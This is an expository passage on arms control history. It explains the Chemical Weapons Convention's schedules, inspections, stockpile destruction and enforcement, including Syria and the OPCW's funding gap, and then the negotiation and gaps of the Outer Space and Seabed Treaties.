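Inspectors cannot know what every owner of a toxic chemical intends to do with it, or visit every business that has one. The treaty therefore adds three lists, called schedules, which group chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely they are used for civilian purposes. The schedules determine what governments must report and what inspectors routinely check. The ban itself also covers chemicals that are not on the schedules, such as chlorine.

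| Group | Examples | Sites must report above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no civilian use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g in most cases | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2: modest civilian use | Thiodiglycol, some flame retardants | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the reporting level |
| Schedule 3: large-scale civilian use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
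| Other organic chemicals | Many pesticides and plastics ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or testing protective equipment. The last row covers plants that make no scheduled chemicals but might be able to. A pesticide factory, for instance, can have much of the equipment and expertise that a nerve-agent factory needs.

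Thiodiglycol shows how the system works. Manufacturers use it as a solvent in inks and dyes, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step, and Iraq imported hundreds of tonnes of it in the 1980s. A site must report thiodiglycol if it makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne a year, and sites that exceed ten tonnes are open to routine inspection.

Suppose an ink factory uses 40 tonnes a year. The company reports the amount, the location and the purpose to its national authority, an office that every party must set up. It also reports how much it expects to use the following year. The national authority passes these figures to the OPCW in The Hague. If the factory used only 800 kg, it would not have to report. If it used five tonnes, it would have to report but would not face routine inspection.

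The OPCW can send inspectors to an ink factory that uses 40 tonnes of the chemical a year, on 48 hours' notice and for up to four days. They tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and may take samples. Suppose the factory started the year with 5 tonnes in stock, bought 42 and ended with 4. It should have used 43 tonnes, but production records show only 40 going into ink, so the inspectors ask about the other three. The company may have sold some or thrown away a spoiled batch, and it should have paperwork to prove it. The inspectors also look for signs that the site is making Schedule 1 chemicals, such as safety equipment that an ink factory would not need.

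The OPCW can also compare what the exporting and importing governments report about the same chemical. If one government reports exporting 60 tonnes and the buyer's government reports importing 20, the OPCW can ask both to explain. Such mismatches are common and usually come from different ways of keeping records, so by themselves they are weak evidence of wrongdoing.

Since 2000, the treaty has barred members from trading Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside it. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to those states require a certificate stating how the buyer will use them. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. An Egyptian ink factory therefore cannot lawfully buy thiodiglycol in bulk from any member. These restrictions give a government with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join.

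This system makes it hard to divert large amounts of a listed chemical from a declared plant, but it is less good at finding undeclared plants. Coverage is also limited. Several thousand sites are open to inspection, but the number of routine industry inspections is due to return to only 241 in 2027, according to Britain's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. Many plants that make only unlisted chemicals can go years without a visit.

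### Why chemical companies helped to write the rules

Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators throughout the 1980s. Iraq's purchases had embarrassed the industry, and companies expected governments to impose inspections even if they didn't cooperate. Taking part let them push for reporting thresholds that spared small users and for time limits that kept plants running. Companies also let governments hold trial inspections at working factories, where negotiators learned which records were useful and how long a visit needed to be.

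The American chemical industry later lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. Its trade association warned that the trade limits could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

Companies worried most about trade secrets. An inspector who checks how much thiodiglycol goes into an ink could learn the recipe. The treaty has an annex on confidentiality, and the OPCW sorts sensitive information into three levels of secrecy and limits which employees can see it. Staff remain bound to secrecy after they leave. At sensitive sites, the hosts can cover equipment or withhold documents if they offer another way to show that they are not making weapons, a practice called managed access. A commission settles disputes over leaks. In the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of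 the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), its deputy head called the confidentiality policy essential because of the "intrusive verification measures."

These protections helped make inspection acceptable. Governments never reached a similar arrangement for biological weapons, and the United States rejected one proposed inspection system partly to protect proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues.

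### The inspection that nobody has requested

The negotiators created the challenge inspection to find undeclared weapons. Any party can demand one anywhere in another party's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. It may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The 41 elected members of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection they consider abusive, but only if three-quarters of them vote to do so within 12 hours.

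The United States has accused Russia and Iran of violating the treaty, but no government has publicly requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's nearly three decades. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned about a site. The accused state can use managed access to gain time and may be able to remove the evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim vindication, and it may demand an inspection in return. The threat of a challenge inspection could still deter some cheating, but this is hard to prove and becomes less plausible the longer no government requests one.

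The United States has also weakened the rule at home. Its 1998 law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and forbids inspectors from taking samples out of the country. The treaty allows neither, and other governments could cite the American law to justify their own restrictions.

### Destroying 72,304 tonnes

Eight states declared chemical weapons when they joined the convention or afterward. Their declared stocks came to 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student simulations of the OPCW. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. The rest belonged to Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Syria. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction and checked the amounts.

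Destroying the stockpiles took much longer than planned. The treaty set a deadline of 2007, with a possible extension to 2012, but Russia finished in 2017. The United States took until July 2023, partly because people living near the storage depots objected to incinerators and the army had to develop other methods. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) called the completion "a great success". The praise is fair, because international inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, which the NPT has never required of the five nuclear powers.

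Some older weapons remain in China, where Japanese forces left large numbers of chemical munitions in 1945. The treaty makes Japan responsible for destroying them. In November 2026, China complained that Japan had missed its deadlines, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). Destroying the declared stockpiles also did not establish whether any government had hidden other weapons.

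### Syria joined and kept some of its weapons

On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces fired sarin-filled rockets into rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The attack killed more than 1,200 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). Syria had not yet joined the convention. It did so within weeks, under American and Russian pressure and to avert threatened air strikes, according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had carried the last of them out by June 2014.

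By then Syrian helicopters were already dropping barrels of chlorine. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for that attack and for several chlorine attacks. The team also found that the sarin contained chemical traces matching the government's original stockpile, which suggested that Syria had not given up everything.

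Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation in November 2017. The OPCW's members could act without the Security Council, and in June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify attackers itself. Its new investigation team concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in Ltamenah in March 2017 and in Saraqib in February 2018. The European Union cited these findings, according to Timeturk's *EU welcomes chemical weapons watchdog decision on Syria*. The team later blamed the Syrian government for the chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that Syria had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

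Another OPCW team spent years questioning Syria about gaps in its declaration. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly, but CSIS's *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World*, published before the government fell, reported that 17 of the 24 issues the team had raised were still unresolved. In April 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member in this way, according to Newsday. The inspectors had identified both the attacks and the false declaration, but the punishment did not make President Bashar al-Assad give up the remaining weapons.

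Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW council's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) described the change as an opportunity after "more than 11 years of obstruction". In Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a UN official said the OPCW had information about more than a hundred suspected sites beyond those Assad had declared. The OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of previously hidden chemical weapons in May 2026.

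Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to regain its rights once the OPCW's director-general reported that it had completed a set of required steps, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). On 9 July 2026, the Executive Council restored those rights while the search and destruction were still under way. DW reported that the council cited a "significant change in circumstances" and adopted the decision by consensus, with 67 states sponsoring it. This rewarded a cooperating government but gave up some leverage before the weapons were gone.

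### Poisonings and allegations elsewhere

Outside Syria, attackers have mostly used small amounts of poison. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) lists Iraq, Malaysia and the United Kingdom as other places with documented use since the treaty began. Islamic State fighters used chemical weapons in Iraq. In Malaysia, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017.

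In the British case, a Novichok poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury in March 2018. In July it killed Dawn Sturgess, a local woman whose partner had found the discarded bottle. The OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity but did not say who had used it. The British government, and later a public inquiry, blamed Russia. In 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the schedules. Navalny was poisoned nine months later. At the 2021 conference, 55 states issued a joint statement about his poisoning, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, but Russia has never accepted responsibility.

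OPCW teams have visited Ukraine several times, and laboratories found riot control agents in samples from the front. Tear gas, one such agent, is far less deadly than sarin, but it can drive soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire. The OPCW has not said who used the agents. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, treats the results as confirmation that Russia did. The American government had concluded the same in 2024 and also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies the accusations.

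The accusation against Sudan comes from the United States, not the OPCW. In 2025 the State Department determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before, during its war with a rival paramilitary force, and imposed sanctions. Press reports identified the chemical as chlorine. Sudan's government denied the charge. The State Department published little of its evidence, so outsiders have less reason to trust this finding than the OPCW's detailed reports on Syria.

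### An inspectorate short of money

The OPCW depends on annual dues from its members, and the United States pays the largest share. Koblentz warned in October, in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026), that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The United States had paid only about 20 percent of its 2026 dues, according to a Washington Post figure repeated in Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026).

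The annual conference of the parties met in The Hague in November 2026. On 23 November, the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organization was missing about €21 million, a quarter of its €83 million budget. She had already told staff that operations would pause in December, and the work of destroying weapons in Syria may have to stop for lack of money, according to Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. Assad had obstructed this work for years, but the government in Damascus was now cooperating with the inspectors.

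At the same conference, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council. It received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported. The members had found a way to penalize a state that many of them accuse of using chemical weapons, but the penalty is mild, and Russia keeps its vote in the full conference.

### Did states give up only what they could spare?

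The convention is probably the best existing model for controlling a dual-use technology through inspections. It covers a large private industry, applies the same rules to every member and has verified real disarmament. CSIS's *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat* describes the rules against chemical weapons as "one of the most robust normative structures in the international system." Skeptics reply that the ban was easy because armies no longer wanted the weapon. Even Erath (2026), who calls for more support for the inspectors in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, mentions a general view that chemical weapons have "little military utility."

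The skeptics are right about much of this. Eight years before the treaty opened for signature, the United States had already decided to destroy most of its stockpile. Most of the countries that joined had no chemical weapons to give up. Syria valued its arsenal as a counterweight to Israel's nuclear weapons, and it joined only when it faced air strikes. After Syria joined, Assad kept using gas because it was a cheap way to terrorize people and drive them out of shelters.

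Still, the superpowers had not lost all interest in chemical weapons. American factories produced new nerve-agent weapons until 1990, and Soviet chemists kept working on Novichok agents while Soviet diplomats negotiated the ban. Iraq's war with Iran had also shown that gas could be effective against poorly protected troops. Even governments that saw little use for chemical weapons had reason to fear a neighbor having them, and a ban without inspections would have done little to reassure them.

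The skeptics also overlook the inspections that states and companies accepted along with the ban. Foreign inspectors can enter private factories, read production records and take samples, and companies agreed to this even though they valued their secrets highly. The convention is therefore stronger evidence that governments can inspect a dual-use industry than that they will give up a weapon they badly want. Whether inspectors could check AI in a similar way is a separate question. Chemical companies also had little to lose from the ban, because almost none of their income came from weapons. An ink maker would have fought a treaty that limited its ink sales, but it could easily promise not to make mustard gas.

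## Why did Cold War rivals keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the seabed?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 required much less of governments than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which made them destroy weapons they already had. Neither superpower had stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit or on the ocean floor when it promised not to. Like the later ban on blinding lasers, both treaties are pre-emptive bans, which states agree on before anyone has widely deployed the weapon.

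### The fear of orbiting bombs

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and some American officers concluded that bombs would soon follow it into orbit. Buono (2025), in *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, writes that they hoped bombs in orbit would be ready for use within minutes, be hard for an enemy to destroy, and need few personnel. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged fear of Soviet bombs in orbit. After two cosmonauts orbited the Earth in 1961, he announced that his country could replace them with "other loads that can be directed to any place on earth."

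The United States and the Soviet Union were already exploding nuclear weapons in space. On 9 July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. According to *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (Cotterell, 2026), the explosion damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or launched in the following weeks. President Kennedy, who had promised to put people on the Moon, worried that more tests would endanger astronauts. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in space, but it did not ban keeping nuclear weapons there.

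As a way to attack cities, an orbiting bomb has serious drawbacks. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km per second, and a bomb released from it keeps that speed. To make the bomb fall straight down, a rocket has to cancel all of it. If the rocket's exhaust leaves at 3 km per second, the ratio of the mass at the start to the mass at the end is:

e^(7.8 / 3) ≈ 13.5

Dropping a one-tonne warhead straight down from orbit would take about 12.5 tonnes of fuel, which another rocket would first have to lift there. Slowing the warhead by only 0.3 km per second takes about 100 kg of fuel, but the warhead lands thousands of kilometers farther along its path. In a report for Congress, the Rand Corporation, a government-funded think tank, also found that a vertical drop was impractical and a long, gradual descent was feasible.

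The satellite also has to be in the right place. It circles the Earth about every 90 minutes while the planet turns beneath it, so each pass crosses the equator some 2,500 km west of the last. A given city might come within reach only a few times a day, whereas a missile in a silo can launch at any moment and arrive in half an hour. Keeping a bomb within reach of Moscow at all times would have taken a fleet of satellites, all on paths that Soviet radar could track.

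Senior American officials therefore saw little value in putting nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1955 the National Security Council called satellites "a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. In 1958 the deputy defense secretary, Donald Quarles, forbade the Air Force to include orbital bombing in its plans. Roswell Gilpatric, who later held the same post, said publicly in September 1962 that stationing nuclear weapons in orbit was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future.

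The Joint Chiefs of Staff were less sure. They told Kennedy that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles in silos and submarines. They warned that a ban would hamper military space programs, set a precedent for arms control without inspections, and let the Soviet Union develop such a weapon in secret. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought bombs in orbit might make war less likely, because an attacker could not count on destroying them all in a surprise strike.

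The government's disarmament agency replied that each new weapon would prompt a countermeasure, then a way around it, and so on. If one side fell behind, the other might be tempted to strike. The concern was purely about stability, since nobody involved thought orbital bombs were worse for their victims than the missiles both sides already had.

### A promise without inspectors

Canada proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space in 1962. Until then the superpowers had discussed the idea only as part of general disarmament, which neither expected to happen. American officials at first advised Kennedy to oppose the plan because it included no inspections. Kennedy asked whether a simple declaration, with each side monitoring the other by its own means, might still serve American interests.

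His officials eventually agreed, and in October 1962, just after the Cuban missile crisis began, they approached Soviet diplomats. The diplomats replied that the United States would also have to give up its bases in Europe and Asia. Within a year of the crisis, the Soviet government had dropped this condition. The crisis had frightened both sides, and the Soviet Union now had useful spy satellites of its own, so it stopped objecting to American ones. Buono considers this tacit acceptance the United States' biggest gain.

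On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. The resolution was not binding and had no provisions for verification. According to *Outer Space Treaty*, a short negotiating history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States accepted the lack of verification because it thought its tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. Those systems could not, however, show what was inside a satellite.

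### The race to the Moon

The resolution left open who could own the Moon. In December 1965 the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, predicted that the world would need a treaty on the subject within a few years. Less than two months later the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon. American diplomats feared that one side would land people and claim territory before any binding rule forbade it. Such a claim could shut other countries out and extend Cold War disputes to the Moon.

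The United States and the Soviet Union had a model in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which set aside existing claims to the continent and banned military activity there. In June 1966 each country submitted a draft treaty for space, and the American negotiator Arthur Goldberg later recalled that the two sides agreed on about 80 percent from the start. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The United States accepted the wider scope because it did not interfere with any American plans.

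Inspection was harder to settle. The Americans wanted full access at all times to any base on the Moon. The Soviet delegates wanted visits to be reciprocal. The Americans suspected a trick, because a government that never asked to see anyone else's base could then claim that nobody had a right to see its own. The Soviet side also demanded that any country hosting a satellite-tracking station for one party host one for every other party. Brazil, Japan and other hosts of American stations objected. Buono writes that the Soviet Union eventually dropped the tracking-station demand and the United States accepted reciprocity.

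Countries with no space programs wanted more from the treaty. At Brazil's urging, the negotiators took a promise that exploration would benefit all countries out of the preamble and put it in Article I. India called it "disastrous" that the ban left out conventional weapons. Liberia's president, William Tubman, proposed that all countries pause space exploration for up to ten years. The superpowers conceded the general principle of shared benefit but kept control of the military terms.

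### What the Outer Space Treaty prohibits

The non-appropriation rule in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from acquiring any part of space, including the Moon, by declaring sovereignty, by use, by occupation or by any other means. Planting a flag or running a base for fifty years therefore gives a government no title to the ground. After American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon in July 1969, Congress declared by law that it was not a territorial claim. The rule appealed to both superpowers while neither knew who would land first, because it guaranteed access to whichever came second.

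Article IV contains the arms control rules, which are stricter on the Moon than in orbit. It bans the parties from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, on celestial bodies, or anywhere else in space. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and maneuvers on celestial bodies. Those additional bans don't apply in orbit, where militaries have always been free to operate satellites.

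Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for the interests of others and to avoid harmful contamination. A government with reason to believe that its plans could harmfully interfere with other countries' activities must consult them first, but they cannot block the plan. China held no such consultations before it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in January 2007, leaving thousands of pieces of debris in orbit.

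Article XII lets parties to the treaty visit each other's bases and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice, but it does not apply to satellites. When American senators asked in 1967 whether the United States could check Soviet satellites for nuclear weapons, officials said it could not. Cyrus Vance, a senior official, conceded that the Soviet Union could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit unnoticed but argued that so few would pose no significant threat. The Senate approved the treaty 88 to 0.

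Vance's argument explains why a treaty about nuclear weapons could work without inspectors. When each side had thousands of missiles, a handful of hidden bombs would change very little. The argument doesn't apply to weapons that could shift the balance even in small numbers.

### The weapons it left alone

The treaty permits long-range missiles, which only pass through space, and does not define "weapons of mass destruction." The term is usually taken to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*.

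The Soviet Union was already testing a weapon close to what the treaty banned. On 25 January 1967, two days before its ambassador signed the treaty in Washington, it carried out the first fully successful flight of a "fractional orbital" missile. This weapon would enter a low orbit, then brake to drop its warhead before completing a full circle. It could fly as low as 200 km, where radar would detect it late, and approach the United States from the south, while the American warning radars faced north.

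The Soviet missile was the nearest thing to an orbiting bomb that either side built. When the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced its existence in November 1967, he said it didn't break the treaty because it didn't complete an orbit. Officials at NASA and the State Department disagreed. The White House preferred to treat it as a kind of long-range missile, both because no warhead would go up until a war began and because an accusation of cheating might discredit a treaty less than a month old. McNamara also pointed out that it was less accurate than an ordinary missile and could carry less. The Soviet Union deployed 18 of them and retired them in 1983.

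The gap is still there. In 2021 China tested a weapon that flew most of the way around the world before releasing a glider toward its target.

### A nuclear weapon aimed at satellites

The negotiators of 1966 were thinking about bombs that would fall on cities, but the present dispute concerns a bomb that would explode in orbit and destroy satellites. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing one, and the United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban in Article IV. Russia vetoed it that April, with China abstaining, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). Russia said the resolution should have covered every kind of weapon in space, then offered its own text, which didn't get enough votes. The veto did not change Russia's obligations, because the resolution would only have repeated them.

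The accusation returned in November 2026, when a US Defense Intelligence Agency report described the weapon and warned that it could disable thousands of satellites belonging to countries and companies around the world (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Three days later a group of German news organizations reported that intelligence services in NATO countries expected Russia to launch a satellite carrying such a weapon before the end of the year. Russia reportedly built the satellite, called Sputnik-S, several years ago and keeps it near Moscow. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) describes it as a working version of Kosmos-2553, a satellite already in orbit that Russia used to study the effects of radiation.

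Russia's embassy in Berlin rejected the reports as propaganda and said that Russia strictly observes the treaty. A Kremlin spokesman said they were hardly worth taking seriously, according to The Express Tribune's *NATO believes Russia is ready to launch nuclear-armed satellite, German media say* (2026). The German government took them "very seriously" but would not confirm them, according to Cook's *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (2026). Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Cole in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* that he did not think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit. The claim is plausible but unproven, because the intelligence services have published little that outsiders could check. Cotterell noted on 30 November that no country is known to have placed a nuclear weapon in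 orbit.

Russia's motive is easier to establish than its plans. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) traces a long-standing Soviet and Russian view that destroying American satellites belongs in any plan for nuclear war and helps keep Russia's deterrent credible. Ukrainian troops also depend on Starlink, a network of thousands of small satellites. There are too many to shoot down one at a time, but a nuclear explosion would fill low orbit with radiation and could cripple a large share of them. It would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites, which is one reason to doubt that Russia would use such a weapon except in a desperate war.

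Vance's reassurance to the Senate no longer holds. A few hidden bombs meant little when the targets were cities that missiles could already destroy, but one bomb could disable a satellite network. Inspection therefore matters much more now, and the treaty still has no procedure for checking what a satellite carries. Three think tanks concluded in November 2026 that verification is feasible but difficult. Their options include inspecting satellites before launch, running joint experiments on detecting a nuclear weapon in orbit, and agreeing on how to handle disputed evidence. The United States, China and Russia recently agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks, and Cotterell suggests they raise the matter there.

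### Conventional weapons and lunar mines

In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States has weapons in orbit, the first time an American official had acknowledged it. Meink did not describe them, but Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons* judges that they are probably jammers or similar devices, because the American military tries to avoid making debris. Such weapons are lawful in orbit as long as they are not weapons of mass destruction. Article III of the Outer Space Treaty limits their use, because it applies the UN Charter, including its ban on the use of force, to space.

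Interceptors would be a larger step. The United States is developing a missile defense called Golden Dome, which would include armed satellites that hit enemy missiles soon after launch. Each satellite would be over a launch site only briefly, so the system would need a great many. The Space Force plans flight demonstrations in 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*). Twelve contenders had passed the first of four milestones by August (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Guetlein*). Russia and China have called the project destabilizing. An interceptor without a nuclear warhead does not break Article IV, but a country that feared interceptors would stop its missiles would have a new reason to want a weapon that destroys satellites across low orbit.

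Each such program makes India's 1966 complaint look stronger. West (2026) writes in *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* that the old order in space rested on the idea that an arms race could still be prevented, and that this idea "is wavering."

The non-appropriation rule is also under strain. No government has claimed any part of the Moon, but there is a dispute over whether a company can own the lunar ice or metal it digs up. A 2015 American law allows this without claiming any territory for the United States, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare lunar mining to fishing on the high seas, where a boat owns its catch but not the water. Critics answer that fish move and multiply, whereas a mine takes a particular place and uses it up, which comes close to the appropriation "by means of use" that Article II forbids.

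The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring the Moon that dozens of countries have signed since 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also provide for "safety zones" around operations, where others are expected to coordinate their activities. These zones are arguably a way to carry out Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, since a lander can blast nearby equipment with dust. But the most useful ice lies in a few craters near the poles, and a company that set up a zone around one could keep rivals away without anybody claiming sovereignty. China and Russia have not signed and are planning their own lunar base.

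An earlier attempt to settle the rules for the Moon's resources failed. The 1979 Moon Agreement called them the common heritage of mankind and promised an international system to govern them. Fewer than twenty states have joined it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

### Malta's warning about the ocean floor

The phrase "common heritage" came from a speech that Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, gave to the General Assembly's political committee on 1 November 1967. He said the ocean floor held enormous quantities of metals, which advances in engineering were bringing within reach. If governments did nothing, he warned, the countries that got there first would claim what they could use and install weapons to protect their holdings or gain an advantage over rivals, and others would have to respond. Pardo proposed that the seabed beyond national borders should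 belong to nobody, be used only for peaceful purposes and be managed for the benefit of all, especially poor countries.

The law of the time encouraged states to compete for the seabed. A 1958 convention gave each coastal state rights over its continental shelf, the shallow ledge around a land mass, out to a depth of 200 meters or as far beyond that as anyone could exploit the resources. The limit therefore moved outward as drilling technology improved, and in theory coastal states could have divided the whole ocean floor among themselves.

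Pardo had raised concerns about sovereignty and stability together, but governments dealt with them separately. Talks on who owned the seabed led to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. The United States has never joined it, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law. The disarmament conference in Geneva took up the weapons question and finished in less than two years.

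### Two drafts and a trade

The Soviet draft of March 1969 would have banned all military installations on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast. The American draft, two months later, would have banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but its ban would have started 3 miles from the coast.

The Soviet version was closer to what Pardo wanted, and it also suited the Soviet navy. The United States had laid long chains of microphones on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines, and would have had to remove them under full demilitarization. American diplomats argued that the microphones were defensive and that nobody could verify a ban on every military object in the sea, whereas a launch site for nuclear missiles would be large and hard to build unnoticed.

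In October 1969 the two governments presented a joint draft that took the list of banned weapons from the American text and the 12-mile limit from the Soviet one. Article I of the final treaty bars parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or structures designed to store, test or launch them, on or under the seabed beyond that limit. Within the 12 miles, the treaty does not restrict what a coastal state places on its own seabed, and the state may let an ally place weapons under its territorial waters. Other countries may not place them in the part of the zone outside those waters.

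Coastal states sent the joint draft back for revision three times. They mainly worried that verification would give foreign navies a pretext to search their continental shelves, where they claimed the oil and gas. The Soviet Union had wanted to open seabed installations to visitors, as on the Moon. The United States replied that this suited the Moon, where nobody had rights to protect, but not the seabed, where dozens of states did. Smaller countries also worried that a right to verify would be of little use to them, because few of them owned equipment that could examine the deep ocean.

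The final text was meant to satisfy both groups. Observers must not interfere with what others do on the seabed, and they must consult the state responsible for an installation before inspecting it. A country without the equipment to verify compliance may ask another party or the UN for help. Verification must respect the coastal state's rights over its continental shelf, and under a separate article, nothing in the treaty affects any country's claims to the sea. When Canada ratified the treaty, it still declared that it could remove any weapon it found on its shelf.

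Under the Seabed Treaty, the last resort for a suspected violation is the Security Council, where the states most able to build seabed weapons have a veto. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, with El Salvador and Peru against. France, one of the two countries that abstained, has never joined.

### What did the Seabed Treaty stop?

By 1967 the United States had 41 submarines carrying 656 nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union was building a similar fleet. The Seabed Treaty does not restrict submarines, even ones resting on the bottom, because they count as ships. A submarine is also better than a fixed site for nearly every military purpose. It can move if the enemy finds it and come home for repairs. A missile in a capsule on the ocean floor would need no crew, but its owner would have to communicate with it through kilometers of water and guard it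 against an enemy that might cut the cable or steal the warhead.

The superpowers thus gave up an inferior version of a weapon they kept. The parties reviewed the treaty in 1977, 1983 and 1989 and found no violations, as one would expect if nobody wanted the banned version.

Russia may now want nuclear weapons on the seabed. In 2017 Viktor Bondarev, a former air force commander who chaired the defense committee in the upper house of Russia's parliament, spoke of a missile called Skif that could lie on the seabed until needed. In 2025 the German broadcasters NDR and WDR reported that Russia appeared to be testing it. Little else about the missile is public, and no one has confirmed that Russia has deployed it. Deploying it would not necessarily break the Seabed Treaty, which lets Russia put nuclear missiles on the seabed within 12 miles of its own coast. Farther out they would be illegal even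 if a submarine laid them, because the treaty exempts submarines but not the weapons they leave behind. Other governments would have to find a missile capsule on the ocean floor to prove a violation.

### Are cheap early bans worth having?

Governments agreed to both treaties before anyone had deployed the weapons they banned, neither superpower had to scrap anything, and compliance rests mostly on each side watching the other. Critics have long called such bans trivial. When the space treaty appeared, the Chicago Tribune remarked that there was nothing to gain from a military base on the Moon. The historian Walter McDougall later called the treaty's promise of a peaceful sanctuary "all show and no substance," and the political scientist Everett Dolman saw the treaty as a maneuver by which the United States bought time and held back the Soviet Union.

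The negotiators left out of the bans any military activity that had real value. The space treaty does not ban long-range missiles, spy satellites or conventional weapons, and the seabed treaty allows submarines and underwater microphones. Countries without these things asked for wider bans and did not get them.

Defenders reply that a ban is easy to accept only if it comes early. Once a weapon exists, it has a budget, factories, and officers whose careers depend on it, and the other side has started work on a response. In the early 1960s the Air Force was already studying orbital weapons, and the Joint Chiefs expected them to improve. An agreement that required almost no sacrifice in 1963 might have been impossible ten years later. Each side had been inclined to build such weapons mainly out of fear that the other would, so the ban also removed a reason for hedging. Hal Brands, another historian,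 credits the space treaty with creating the atmosphere that made more ambitious agreements such as the NPT possible.

Buono rejects the simple version of both accounts, arguing that the treaty was more than a propaganda exercise but did little to slow the development of conventional space weapons in the 1970s and 1980s.

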